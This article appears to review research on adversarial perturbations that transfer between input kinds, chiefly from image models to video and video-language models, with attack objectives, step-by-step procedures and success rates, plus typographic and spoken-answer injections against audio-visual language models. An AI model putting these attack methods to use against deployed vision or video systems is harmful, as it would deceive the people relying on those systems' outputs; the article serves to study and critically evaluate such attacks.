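# Do adversarial perturbations transfer between input modalities, and do shared low-level features explain it?

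## What does it mean for a perturbation to transfer between modalities?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In most of the familiar examples, the input is a photograph and the changes to its pixel values are too small for a person to notice. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reprint a well-known case in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after such a change.

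A perturbation computed on one model often causes errors in another, even one with a different design. Researchers call this transfer, and for years they studied it mostly within a single modality, or kind of input, such as still images, video, point clouds (sets of points in space that describe a shape), audio or text. Then Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* that perturbations computed on image models also made video models fail. They attributed this to similar low-level features in the two kinds of model. Other researchers use "cross-modal" for setups that have little in common with this one, and success in one setup may be no evidence about another.

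### Budget, surrogate and target

Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers. For a photograph these are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Let y be the correct label and δ the perturbation, so that the model f receives x + δ. The attacker sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single number in the list. A loss function L measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Training pushes the loss down, and an attack pushes it up:

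maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred attacks. It follows common practice and sets ε at 16/255, which is 16 steps on the pixel scale, or about 6 per cent of its range.

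An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient g, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. For a small δ the loss goes up by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ spends the whole budget in the direction of gᵢ's sign, so the best single step is

δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014. Many later attacks repeat it in smaller steps and clip the total perturbation to the allowed size after each step.

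For example, a linear classifier could multiply each of four pixels by a weight, add the results and a constant, and output "cat" if the total is above zero. If the weights are (0.5, −0.25, 0.25, −0.5), the constant is 5 and the pixels are (100, 120, 140, 110), the score is 50 − 30 + 35 − 55 + 5 = 5, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". Raising the loss here means lowering the score, so the attack lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. With ε = 4, the perturbation is (−4, +4, −4, +4). This lowers the score by 4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 4 × 1.5 = 6, to −1. The classifier no longer outputs "cat", although no pixel has changed by more than 4 steps out of 255. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and a small change to each can add to the change in the score.

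The attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target, without having used the target's weights. A target with weights (0.4, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2) and constant 32 scores the clean picture at 4 and the perturbed one at −0.8, so the perturbation transfers. A target with weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and constant −165 scores both pictures at 5 because the effects of the four changes cancel, so the perturbation does not transfer. Between linear models, transfer depends on how far the weights agree in sign, with larger weights counting for more. In a deep network the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it is puzzling that two separately trained networks should have gradients that agree.

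The attack success rate is the share of inputs, correctly classified before the attack, that the target gets wrong after it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a "fooling rate", which is, among the examples that mislead the surrogate, the share that also mislead the target. Suppose 500 of 1,000 perturbed images mislead the surrogate, and 300 of those 500 and 20 of the others mislead the target. The fooling rate is 300/500, or 60 per cent, and the attack success rate is 320/1,000, or 32 per cent.

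A high success rate on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of transfer. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested the attacks on VGG-16 and ViT. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes relations among them. The one-step attack succeeded on 49.2 per cent of images against ResNet-50, 54.6 per cent against VGG-16 and only 11.9 per cent against ViT. With ten smaller steps, the rate rose to 99.6 per cent on ResNet-50 but fell to 36.5 per cent on VGG-16 and 7.5 per cent on ViT. The usual explanation is that the extra steps overfit to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that the target lacks.

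### Which features are "low-level"?

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, write a network as f(x) = w · φ(x). φ(x) is a list of features that the network computes from the input, and w is a set of weights that turns those features into an answer. The last step is therefore the linear classifier from the cat example, applied to features instead of pixels. The network computes φ in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

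One example is the small music classifier in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019). Its input is a spectrogram of 257 × 431 cells, a picture of sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. The first layer slides 32 filters of 3 × 3 cells over the spectrogram, so each output depends on nine neighbouring cells. Each output of the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the spectrogram. After a step that shrinks the output maps by half, two more layers with 64 filters each widen the patch to 14 × 14. A layer of 1,024 units is the first to combine information from the whole spectrogram, and ten outputs follow, one per genre.

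Low-level features are the outputs of the early layers. Each covers a patch only a few cells wide, so they are simple patterns, such as edges, textures and colour contrasts in a photograph, or perhaps the onset of a note in a spectrogram. "Intermediate features" is a much broader term for the activations of any layer between input and output. Wei and colleagues give a similar "low-level feature space" as their motivation, but their measurements and attack concern intermediate features, and evidence about intermediate features is not necessarily evidence about low-level ones.

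### Four arrangements under one name

A perturbation δ is an array of numbers, one for each position in the input x, and x + δ is defined only if the two arrays have the same shape. A 224 × 224 × 3 array of pixel changes can't be added to a sound recording of 110,250 samples. Adding a perturbation to text is even harder, because a language model receives a sentence as a list of integers that index a vocabulary, and adding 4 to one of them would swap in an unrelated word.

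Transferring a perturbation δ to another modality requires a rule c that converts one kind of input into the other. The target model then receives c(x + δ) instead of c(x), so the perturbation to its input is c(x + δ) − c(x). This difference may exceed the original limit on perturbation size, and it may no longer move the target model towards an error.

**Shared input format.** Perturbations made with an image model can be applied to video almost directly. A video clip is an array of T × H × W × C numbers (frames, height, width, colour channels), and each frame is an ordinary picture. Wei and colleagues used 32-frame clips, so their attack ran on the image model once per frame and then stacked the 32 perturbed frames in order. The video model receives the same pixel changes, under the same ε. Three-dimensional shapes can be handled similarly if they are rendered as pictures. *Boosting Adversarial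 Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) includes tests of image-model perturbations on classifiers that take rendered views of a shape. These perturbations change the rendered pictures but not the shape's geometry.

Visible and infrared images also share a format, but their content can differ. In *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that look for the same person across camera images. They object to an earlier design that applied one perturbation to both visible and near-infrared images, because the two kinds of image arise from different physical principles. The objection has some force, since models that work only with visible images rely on the colour of clothing, which near-infrared does not record. Their own method trains separate perturbation generators for visible, near-infrared and thermal images,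 all under the same bound on the largest change. It still makes use of the shared format, because during training they feed infrared images into the part of the surrogate model meant for visible ones, and visible images into the part meant for infrared.

**Two convertible forms of one signal.** Koerich and colleagues perturbed spectrograms, then had to convert them back into audio to test a second network that takes the raw waveform. Five seconds of their audio is 110,250 samples as a waveform and 257 × 431 cells as a spectrogram. The spectrogram records how strong each frequency is at each moment but discards the phase (where each wave is in its cycle), which is needed to recover the waveform exactly. So they saved the original phase, combined it with the perturbed strengths and inverted the transform. The conversion alone did not reduce the waveform network's accuracy, which was 78.29 per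 cent on clean audio converted to a spectrogram and back, and 77.99 per cent on the originals. For mel spectrograms, which compress the frequencies into 64 bands, they had to estimate the phase, and even unperturbed audio came back too noisy to use.

The target here receives a change in air pressure over time that corresponds to the change in the spectrogram. The spectrogram's ε does not directly measure the size of this pressure change. The waveform network in this experiment also begins with a fixed bank of filters that splits the sound into frequency bands, so its first layer computes something close to a spectrogram. This built-in low-level similarity makes the pair an easier test of transfer than the difference in format suggests.

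**A shared embedding space.** Some models have a separate encoder for each modality and are trained so that related inputs, such as a picture of a dog and a recording of barking, produce vectors that are close together. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) perturbed an image or a sound until its vector was close to that of another item they had chosen, such as a text. They minimised 1 − cos(a, b), where a is the vector of the perturbed input, b is the vector of the chosen item, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Programs that generate text or pictures from the vector then produced output based on the chosen item.

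In this arrangement, the attacker perturbs only the image, so only the image's vector changes, and the audio or text model never receives the perturbation. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbed images on OpenCLIP encoders and tried them on image classification with ImageBind and AudioCLIP. Because the surrogate and target models both took images, this tests ordinary transfer between image models, and "cross-modal" describes only the attacker's goal.

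Some attacks have only their meaning in common across modalities. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) gave models that take video, sound and text the same false answer as part of the text prompt, as synthesised speech mixed into the soundtrack, or as writing on the video frames. They measured success as the share of replies that matched the false answer. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash picked that answer for 9.53 per cent of clean clips, compared with 53.82 per cent with the text prompt, 43.41 per cent with speech and 56.72 per cent with on-screen writing. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the text prompt was the most effective, raising the rate from 17.67 to 76.90 per cent.

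Here the conversion rule is a speech synthesiser or a caption, and only the wording survives the conversion. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) also turn text into speech. In *The Alignment Curse*, they link the transfer to training that brings a model's internal representations of the spoken and written versions of a sentence close together. The injected sentence in Chen and Ghadiyaram's experiment has no ε, needs no gradient and may well be audible to a listener, so it falls outside the definition of an adversarial perturbation. Its effect also depends on how well the target model understands language. PandaGPT, which has weak speech recognition, showed little change on WorldSense (25.27 per cent clean, 25.75 per cent attacked). An edge detector shared by two networks could not produce such results, so they do not test whether low-level features explain transfer.

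### Three candidate explanations

The shared-features explanation is that two models respond to the same patterns in their inputs, so a change that disrupts those patterns for one disrupts them for the other. The shared-architecture explanation is that networks built from the same operations, such as convolutions, process inputs in similar ways and so have similar weak points. The shared-training explanation, a version of which Gupta and colleagues propose, is that models learn similar functions from input to output if they are trained on similar data for similar goals, or started from one another's weights. An input that causes errors in one would then cause errors in the other, even where their internal features differ.

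These are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues attribute the similarity of features in image and video models mainly to the similarity of their convolutions, which would make architecture the cause and shared features the result. A comparison of sound classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) has the same problem. Perturbations from models that take spectrograms did worst against models that take raw audio, which points to the form of the input. But the only perturbations that worked against a raw-audio DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) came from another DenseNet, which points to architecture.

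## How well do perturbations made on image models fool video models?

Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on image models and tested them on six video models. Their strongest attack succeeded on an average of 77.88 per cent of clips from one dataset and 65.68 per cent from another. Many later attacks keep the main idea of their method, which they named Image To Video (I2V). For comparison, they also computed perturbations on video models, and most of these transferred less well to other video models than the image-model perturbations did.

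### The attack, step by step

An action-recognition model names the action in a short video clip, for example "catching or throwing baseball". The image models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with no such category. An attacker who has only an image model therefore can't raise that model's loss on the correct label, because the label isn't one of its outputs.

I2V needs no labels. It changes each frame so that the image model's intermediate features stop resembling those of the clean frame. If g_l(xⁱ) is the list of activations that frame xⁱ produces at layer l of the image model, the attack solves

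minimise cos(g_l(xⁱ + δ), g_l(xⁱ)) over δ, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

The cosine of two lists a and b is a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a.

1. Add 0.01 of a pixel step to every value in the frame. With no change at all, the cosine would be at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero, and the attack could not start.
2. Pass the clean frame and the changed frame through the image model as far as layer l, and compute the cosine between the two lists of activations.
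3. Compute the gradient of the cosine with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels so as to lower it. An optimiser called Adam sets the size of each change from the gradients so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 60 updates, then clip every pixel's total change to ε = 16/255.
5. Do the same for every other frame, and put the frames back in order.

Suppose the layer has four features and the clean frame produces (3, 4, 0, 0). A perturbed frame that produces (6, 8, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the clean frame, because scaling all the features by the same factor doesn't change the cosine. A perturbed frame that produces (4, 3, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.96, and one that produces (0, 0, 2, 5) has a cosine of 0. Many layers end by replacing negative values with zero, which makes 0 the lowest possible cosine. To reach it, the perturbation has to suppress the features that the clean frame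 activates and activate others.

Wei and colleagues explain why this should cause errors using the image model's last layer, where the score of the correct class is w · g(x) and w is that class's list of weights. In a network that classifies x correctly, w and g(x) point in similar directions, so turning the features away from g(x) also turns them away from w, and the score drops. The same explanation applies to a video model only if the perturbation also turns that model's features. To argue that it does, they rely on the similarity they measured between the two kinds of model.

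### Results on six video models

The surrogates were four convolutional image classifiers: AlexNet, SqueezeNet 1.1, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. The targets were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of three types of action-recognition model. Non-local networks (NL) relate distant parts of a clip to one another. SlowFast processes the clip at two speeds, one suited to appearance and one to motion. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) merges features from several layers to recognise actions of different tempos.

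The clips came from Kinetics-400 (about 240,000 videos of 400 human actions) and UCF-101 (13,320 videos of 101 actions). Wei and colleagues drew one clip per action from those that all six models classified correctly. Each success rate is therefore based on 400 clips for Kinetics-400 and 101 for UCF-101, where one clip changes the rate by about one percentage point.

They compared I2V with dispersion reduction, an earlier attack that lowers the standard deviation of a layer's activations so that no part of the picture stands out. Dispersion reduction was designed to transfer between tasks, such as classification and object detection. Both attacks used the same image models and settings. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the six video models.

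| Image model | I2V, Kinetics | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics | I2V, UCF | Dispersion reduction, UCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.3 | 28.2 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| VGG-16 | 55.3 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 20.3 |
| All four together | 77.9 | – | 65.7 | – |

ResNet-101 was the best single surrogate. On Kinetics, its attack success rate ranged from 56.25 per cent against NL-101 to 90.25 per cent against TPN-50. Wei and colleagues suggest that its features are closest to those of the target models, which all have ResNet backbones. The result may therefore be due as much to shared architecture as to anything images and videos have in common.

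The ensemble attack lowers the sum of the cosine similarities from all four image models. On Kinetics, its success rate was only about three percentage points higher than with ResNet-101 alone, and most of that gain came against the two NL models. In some cases it did worse. Against TPN-101 on UCF, the ensemble attack succeeded on 52.47 per cent of clips, compared with 61.38 per cent for ResNet-101 alone.

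Dispersion reduction had the same surrogates, targets and budget as I2V but succeeded only about half as often, or less. On UCF, the version computed on SqueezeNet fooled TPN-101 on five of 101 clips. Changes of up to 16 steps per pixel therefore do not necessarily fool a video model, even when they are designed to disrupt a network's features. The comparison table does not include random noise of the same size, so these low rates are the best available guide to how much of I2V's success comes from simply damaging the picture.

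Wei and colleagues also varied which layer of the image model they attacked. They tried four layers in each model, from bottom to top, such as the four main blocks of ResNet-101. Attacking the second or third layer worked better than attacking the first or last. An explanation based on low-level features would seem to predict the best results from the earliest layer, so this is some evidence against it. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because a perturbation can reach the middle layers only by passing through the early ones, and it may well disturb edges and textures on the way.

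For all these figures, Wei and colleagues chose the layer, the number of steps and the step size by checking success against the same Kinetics video models they were attacking. A real attacker without access to the target could not tune the attack this way and might do somewhat worse.

### Perturbations made on video models

A perturbation computed on a video model should fool other video models more easily than one computed on an image model, since the surrogate has learned from the same clips and processes motion. Wei and colleagues tested this by running ten existing attacks on NL-101, SlowFast-101 and TPN-101, and for each one counted success only against the four models from the other two families. The table shows some of the Kinetics success rates from their supplement. The last row gives the I2V ensemble's average on the same four targets in each case.

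| Attack | Computed on NL-101 | Computed on SlowFast-101 | Computed on TPN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated small steps (BIM) | 10.9 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| One large step (FGSM) | 41.3 | 46.9 | 58.9 |
| Temporal translation | 44.6 | 40.6 | 20.3 |
| Transferable adversarial perturbations (TAP) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| I2V ensemble (image models only) | 82.5 | 77.8 | 73.4 |

BIM's 10.9 per cent is weak evidence against video surrogates, because BIM overfits to the surrogate, as the iterative attack on ResNet-50 did between image models. A single large step transferred about four times as well from NL-101, and temporal translation, which reduces overfitting by averaging over copies of the clip shifted in time, also did far better than BIM from that model. TAP, which was the best of the ten in two of the three columns here and in all three on UCF, also works by changing intermediate features.

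So the choice of objective can matter more than the choice of modality. These comparisons change both the objective and the surrogate, so it remains unclear how much an attacker loses by using an image model. A cleaner test would run I2V's cosine objective on the middle layers of a video model and compare the result with that of an image model.

Wei and colleagues then strengthened the video-model attacks with a fine-tuning method called ILAF, which adjusts a finished perturbation so that it moves the surrogate's intermediate features further in the same direction. The I2V ensemble still did better in most cases, but on Kinetics the fine-tuned attacks from TPN-101 outperformed it.

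They attribute this exception to motion. They argue that Kinetics contains richer motion than UCF and that TPN-101 captures it better than the other video models, so perturbations from TPN-101 can disrupt motion cues that aren't available to an image model. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the same data. TPN-101 was also the best surrogate for the one-step attack on UCF, where motion should matter less. The fine-tuned attacks from TPN-101 also had a lower score to beat on Kinetics. With TPN-101 as the surrogate, the remaining targets were the NL and SlowFast models, on which the ensemble averaged 73.4 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent on the SlowFast and TPN models. On UCF, the ensemble averaged higher on the NL and SlowFast models (66.6 per cent) than on the SlowFast and TPN models (61.6 per cent). Some of the apparent effect of motion may come from this change of targets.

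### Giving an image model some sense of motion

If image models don't capture motion, an attacker could try to add that ability. Naseer and colleagues did this with frozen image transformers in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues*. They trained a small added module that reads all the frames of a clip and produces one vector per frame, which they call a temporal prompt. The frozen transformer receives these vectors together with the patches of one randomly chosen frame, and a new output layer is trained to classify the action. The attack then raises the loss on the action label and, as in I2V, lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features of the image part.

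They attacked TimeSformer, a video transformer, and ResNet3D, a convolutional video model, again with a budget of 16/255, using eight frames per clip. They report accuracy after the attack. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of correctly classified clips that the attack causes a model to misclassify, which allows a rough comparison with success rates.

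Without temporal prompts, the attack used only the cosine. The best image model for making perturbations was DINO, a transformer that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. With momentum and random resizing of the input, two common aids to transfer, perturbations made on DINO cut accuracy on Kinetics from 75.6 to 51.8 per cent for TimeSformer, a transformer, and from 60.5 to 27.6 per cent for ResNet3D, a convolutional network. Those are success rates of at least 31 and 54 per cent. With temporal prompts, accuracy fell further, to 35.8 per cent for TimeSformer and 18.3 per cent for ResNet3D.

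The techniques added to aid transfer made a large difference. When Naseer and colleagues used plain repeated steps, perturbations made on DINO without prompts left TimeSformer's accuracy at 64.8 per cent. A single step did more harm, leaving it at 54.2 per cent. The cosine objective evidently doesn't prevent overfitting by itself. This may be partly because the experiment applied it to the transformer's final summary of the frame, whereas I2V applies it to a middle layer.

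The image model's training also mattered. DINO, CLIP and DeiT-B have the same transformer design, but CLIP learned from captioned images and DeiT-B from labelled ImageNet images. The same attack without prompts left TimeSformer at 51.8 per cent when made on DINO, 61.0 per cent on CLIP and 57.8 per cent on DeiT-B.

It is less clear that the prompts help because they capture motion. Naseer and colleagues trained them on the target's own training videos and action labels, so the attack gained knowledge of the task along with any knowledge of motion, although they report that the prompts also help without such access. If the prompts helped by capturing motion, they should help most on Something-Something, a dataset in which many labels depend on how an object moves. They removed about three-tenths of TimeSformer's remaining accuracy on both Something-Something (from 22.6 to 15.8 per cent) and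 Kinetics (from 51.8 to 35.8 per cent). This is only weak evidence against the motion explanation, because DINO with prompts classified just 17.4 per cent of Something-Something clips correctly and so had probably learned little about their motion.

*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) targets the similarity between video frames without training on video. It uses image models to compute universal perturbations, which work on many different inputs, and trains them with two losses. One lowers the similarity between clean and perturbed features, much as I2V does. The other lowers the similarity between the universal perturbations themselves, so that neighbouring frames, which normally produce nearly the same features, produce different ones. The attack uses no information about motion and assumes only that video models rely on each frame resembling the next.

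### Video language models

A video language model answers questions about a clip. Its vision encoder turns the frames into vectors, a projector converts these into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four such systems: Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. They counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

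They first ran plain I2V with CLIP's image encoder as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, its average success rate was 35.80 per cent. Perturbations made on Video-LLaMA succeeded 64.14 per cent of the time against Video-LLaMA itself, but only 11.62 to 25.31 per cent of the time against the other three systems. On those three, the Video-LLaMA perturbations averaged 17.3 per cent and I2V averaged 35.6 per cent. An image model was again the better surrogate, at least compared with this kind of video attack.

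The lower success rates in this experiment somewhat overstate transfer. A language model may change its answer after almost any change to the input, and the success rate counts answers that go from right to wrong but not those that go from wrong to right. An older attack, computed on VideoChat, changed 20.74 per cent of Video-LLaMA's correct answers to wrong ones, yet Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 53.81 to 54.08 per cent. Accuracy is therefore a safer measure. I2V lowered it by between 5 and 11 points, depending on the target, so its perturbations do transfer, but less well than the 35.80 per cent success rate suggests.

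Huang and colleagues then replaced CLIP with image language models, which have an encoder, a projector and a language model of their own. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, perturbs the first frame of each short segment, so that 30 per cent of all frames serve as key frames, and lowers three cosines:

- between the clean and perturbed outputs of the vision encoder, averaged over time and over space
- between the clean and perturbed outputs of the projector
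- between the perturbed outputs of the projector and a caption that states the correct answer

With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, the average success rate rose to 57.98 per cent on MSVD-QA. On a second question set, MSRVTT-QA, it rose to 60.76 per cent according to the paper's results table, but 58.26 per cent according to its abstract. Accuracy on MSVD-QA fell by between 20 and 37 points.

Huang and colleagues credit the gain to the interaction between pictures and text, but shared components explain it at least as well. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA reuse the vision encoder and projector of BLIP-2, the surrogate. The attack succeeded 63.09 and 74.91 per cent of the time against these two models, and 48.39 and 45.54 per cent against the other two targets. When Huang and colleagues instead used LLaVA, an image language model with a simpler projector, the rate fell by 13 and 18 points on VideoChat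 and Video-LLaMA but by only 7 and 2 points on Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video. LLaVA still averaged 47.92 per cent, well above plain I2V, so shared components can't explain the whole gain.

Huang and colleagues also say that their attack disrupts "low-level image features", but these features are the vision encoder's outputs, at the end of a deep network. The attack's success is therefore not evidence about edges and textures in particular.

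Their results on copying perturbations between frames bear more directly on motion. An attacker doesn't know which frames the target will sample, so perturbing only the key frames may miss the sampled ones. Without copying, the average success rate was 32.65 per cent. Pasting each key frame's perturbation unchanged onto the rest of its segment, so that the pattern stayed still while the scene moved, raised the rate to 57.98 per cent. Shifting the perturbation to follow moving objects, using an estimate of the motion between frames, raised it to only 42.69 per cent. They suspect that the shifting distorts the perturbation.

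In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on video foundation models, large networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks, and tested them on systems built from those networks. Most of their results therefore concern shared weights, not transfer from images. For instance, perturbations computed on the foundation model VideoMAE reduced the average precision of AdaTAD, a fine-tuned version that locates actions in long videos, from 53.17 to as low as 3.05 per cent.

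One of their experiments helps to isolate motion. They switched parts of the attack's loss on and off and measured the average precision of four action detectors, which was about 50 per cent on clean video. Pushing perturbed features away from clean ones reduced it to 9.93 per cent. Adding a term that made consecutive frames less alike reduced it only slightly further, to 9.07 per cent. Adding instead a term that compares each frame's features with those of the other frames, regardless of order, reduced it to 1.42 per cent, and using both terms reduced it to 1.23 per cent. Breaking the continuity between frames therefore added little, even with a video surrogate and a task that depends on timing.

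Lu and colleagues also used SigLIP, which they list among the video models although it encodes still images and text. At a budget of only 8/255, perturbations made on SigLIP fooled LLaVA-NeXT on an average of 61.39 per cent of questions across three video tasks. LLaVA-NeXT itself contains a SigLIP encoder, so this is close to an attack with full access to the target's vision encoder. Their trial on commercial systems is more informative. At 16/255, perturbations from SigLIP changed 48.8 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3 per cent of GPT-5 mini's, on a sample of at most 100 videos.

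### Driving scenes and quality scores

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) applies perturbations made on TCL, an image-text model, to dashboard video. The attack picks the 60 frames per video that best match a set of captions, runs an object detector on them and perturbs only the areas that contain objects. The perturbation budget is 32/255, twice the usual size. On 800 videos from the driving dataset BDD100K, the attack succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time against Video-LLaVA, 45 per cent against Qwen2.5-VL and 46.9 per cent against Dolphins, a model specialised for driving.

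In a second stage, Bin Jahlan and colleagues used the LanguageBind video encoder to perturb regions where objects had moved between frames. The rates rose to 71 per cent for Video-LLaVA and 84.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, but stayed level at 46.2 per cent for Dolphins. They conclude that disrupting motion is more effective than disrupting single frames. However, the second stage adds another perturbation on top of the first, and a standard measure of similarity to the original frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82. It also introduces a second surrogate, LanguageBind, which Video-LLaVA uses as its own video encoder. A fair test of motion would hold the surrogate and the size of the perturbation fixed.

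Their definition of success is also unusually generous. They asked the model to describe each video before and after the attack, and counted the attack as successful if the two descriptions shared less than half of their words. "A car drives along a city street" and "The vehicle moves down an urban road" have no words in common but mean the same thing. They queried each clean video only once, so we can't tell how often the model rewords its description without an attack.

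Transfer has been harder to achieve between models that score how good a picture or video looks, even within one modality. *IOI* (2024) tested eight attacks on image-quality metrics. Perturbations computed against one metric, PaQ-2-PiQ, had little effect on two others, HyperIQA and TReS. The proposed reasons are that the three metrics have very different architectures and may judge a picture by different regions of it. The paper leaves open how to make invisible perturbations that transfer between video-quality models. Success against action-recognition models therefore doesn't show that perturbations will transfer on every video task.

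### Which results are comparable?

The table lists only attacks computed on image models, without temporal prompts or a video encoder.

| Work | Surrogate | Target | Budget | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | ResNet-101 | Six action-recognition models, Kinetics | 16/255 | 75.0% | Wrong action label |
| Naseer and colleagues | DINO | TimeSformer, ResNet3D, Kinetics | 16/255 | At least 31%, 54% | Wrong action label, estimated from accuracy |
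| Huang and colleagues | CLIP (plain I2V) | Four video language models | 16/255 | 35.8% | Wrong answer, judged by GPT-4o-mini |
| Huang and colleagues | BLIP-2 | The same four | 16/255 | 58.0% | Wrong answer, judged by GPT-4o-mini |
| Lu and colleagues | SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 8/255 | 61.4% | Wrong multiple-choice answer |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | TCL | Video-LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, Dolphins | 32/255 | 32.6%, 45%, 46.9% | Description shares under half its words |

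Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the targets, clips and measure stay the same. Across studies, the first two rows are the most comparable because both concern action labels on Kinetics at the same perturbation budget. But Wei and colleagues attacked a middle layer of a convolutional network and tested only clips that every target had classified correctly, while Naseer and colleagues attacked the output of a transformer and tested a random sample. The gap between 75 and 31 per cent could therefore come from the surrogate, the target, the layer or the choice of clips. The remaining rows differ in budget or in how they define success, or use a surrogate that shares parts with its target, so ranking them would not show which image model makes the best surrogate.

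## Does transfer reach inputs that have less in common than images and video?

Video frames are images, so an image perturbation can be applied to a video model's input without conversion. Most other pairs of modalities have less in common, and there is much less evidence of transfer between them. Many attacks described as cross-modal either used both modalities from the start or changed only one type of input and tested it on models that take that same type. In the clearest positive result outside images and video, changes to music spectrograms survived conversion into sound and caused errors in a second network.

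### Visible and infrared pictures

A person re-identification system takes a query picture of a person and ranks a gallery of other pictures by how likely they are to show the same person. Some systems compare only visible-light pictures, while others compare visible-light pictures with near-infrared ones, for example to find a person filmed at night among pictures taken by day. The usual score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct pictures rank near the top.

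Bian and colleagues measured how much of this score an attack removes when it perturbs the query but not the gallery. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and compared their attack with five earlier ones, three of which are relevant here. MUAP, by Ding and colleagues, is a universal perturbation computed on visible images. Gong and colleagues compute one universal perturbation from visible and near-infrared images together, while Yang and colleagues compute a separate one for each kind of image. The table gives the percentage of the score lost, averaged over eight visible-only models in the first column of results and four visible-infrared models in the other two.

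| Attack | Pictures used to compute it | Visible query, visible gallery | Visible query, infrared gallery | Infrared query, visible gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUAP | Visible | 48.1 | 15.8 | – |
| Gong and colleagues | Visible and near-infrared | 12.0 | 30.1 | 51.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Visible and near-infrared | 31.1 | 22.5 | 52.8 |
| Bian and colleagues | Visible, near-infrared and thermal | 55.9 | 24.4 | 49.0 |

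Only MUAP comes close to testing transfer. It did about a third as much damage to the visible-infrared models as to the visible-only ones, which fits the idea that models trained to match images across the two modalities ignore much of what a visible-only attack disrupts, such as the colour of clothing. The two groups of models also learned from different datasets, which may explain some of the gap. The perturbed images were visible ones, and the target processed them as visible images, so the result does not show a perturbation transferring from visible to infrared.

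The other three attacks used infrared pictures while computing their perturbations, so their results in the last two columns come from joint optimisation. These results show that a single perturbation can work on both kinds of picture. Transfer is the stronger claim that a perturbation computed using only one kind also works on the other.

Gong and colleagues' attack is good evidence that such transfer exists. Near-infrared pictures have one channel instead of three, so Bian and colleagues averaged the perturbation's three colour channels into one before adding it, and it still halved the score. Averaging MUAP's channels in the same way would have been a real test of transfer from visible to infrared. Instead, Bian and colleagues treated the visible-only attacks as unable to produce infrared perturbations and left those results blank.

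Another of their experiments gives evidence about which features the models share. They trained their attack with and without the step that feeds each kind of picture into the part of the surrogate meant for the other kind. Adding the step increased the loss on visible-infrared models from 10.4 to 24.1 per cent for visible queries and from 41.4 to 46.4 per cent for infrared queries. On visible-only models it reduced the loss from 55.1 to 48.2 per cent. Making a perturbation more effective on one type of model apparently makes it less effective on the other, as would happen if the two types relied on partly different features of the same picture. The 10.4 per cent figure is doubtful, however, because the four scores behind it also appear in the paper's main results under a different attack, identical to the decimal. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

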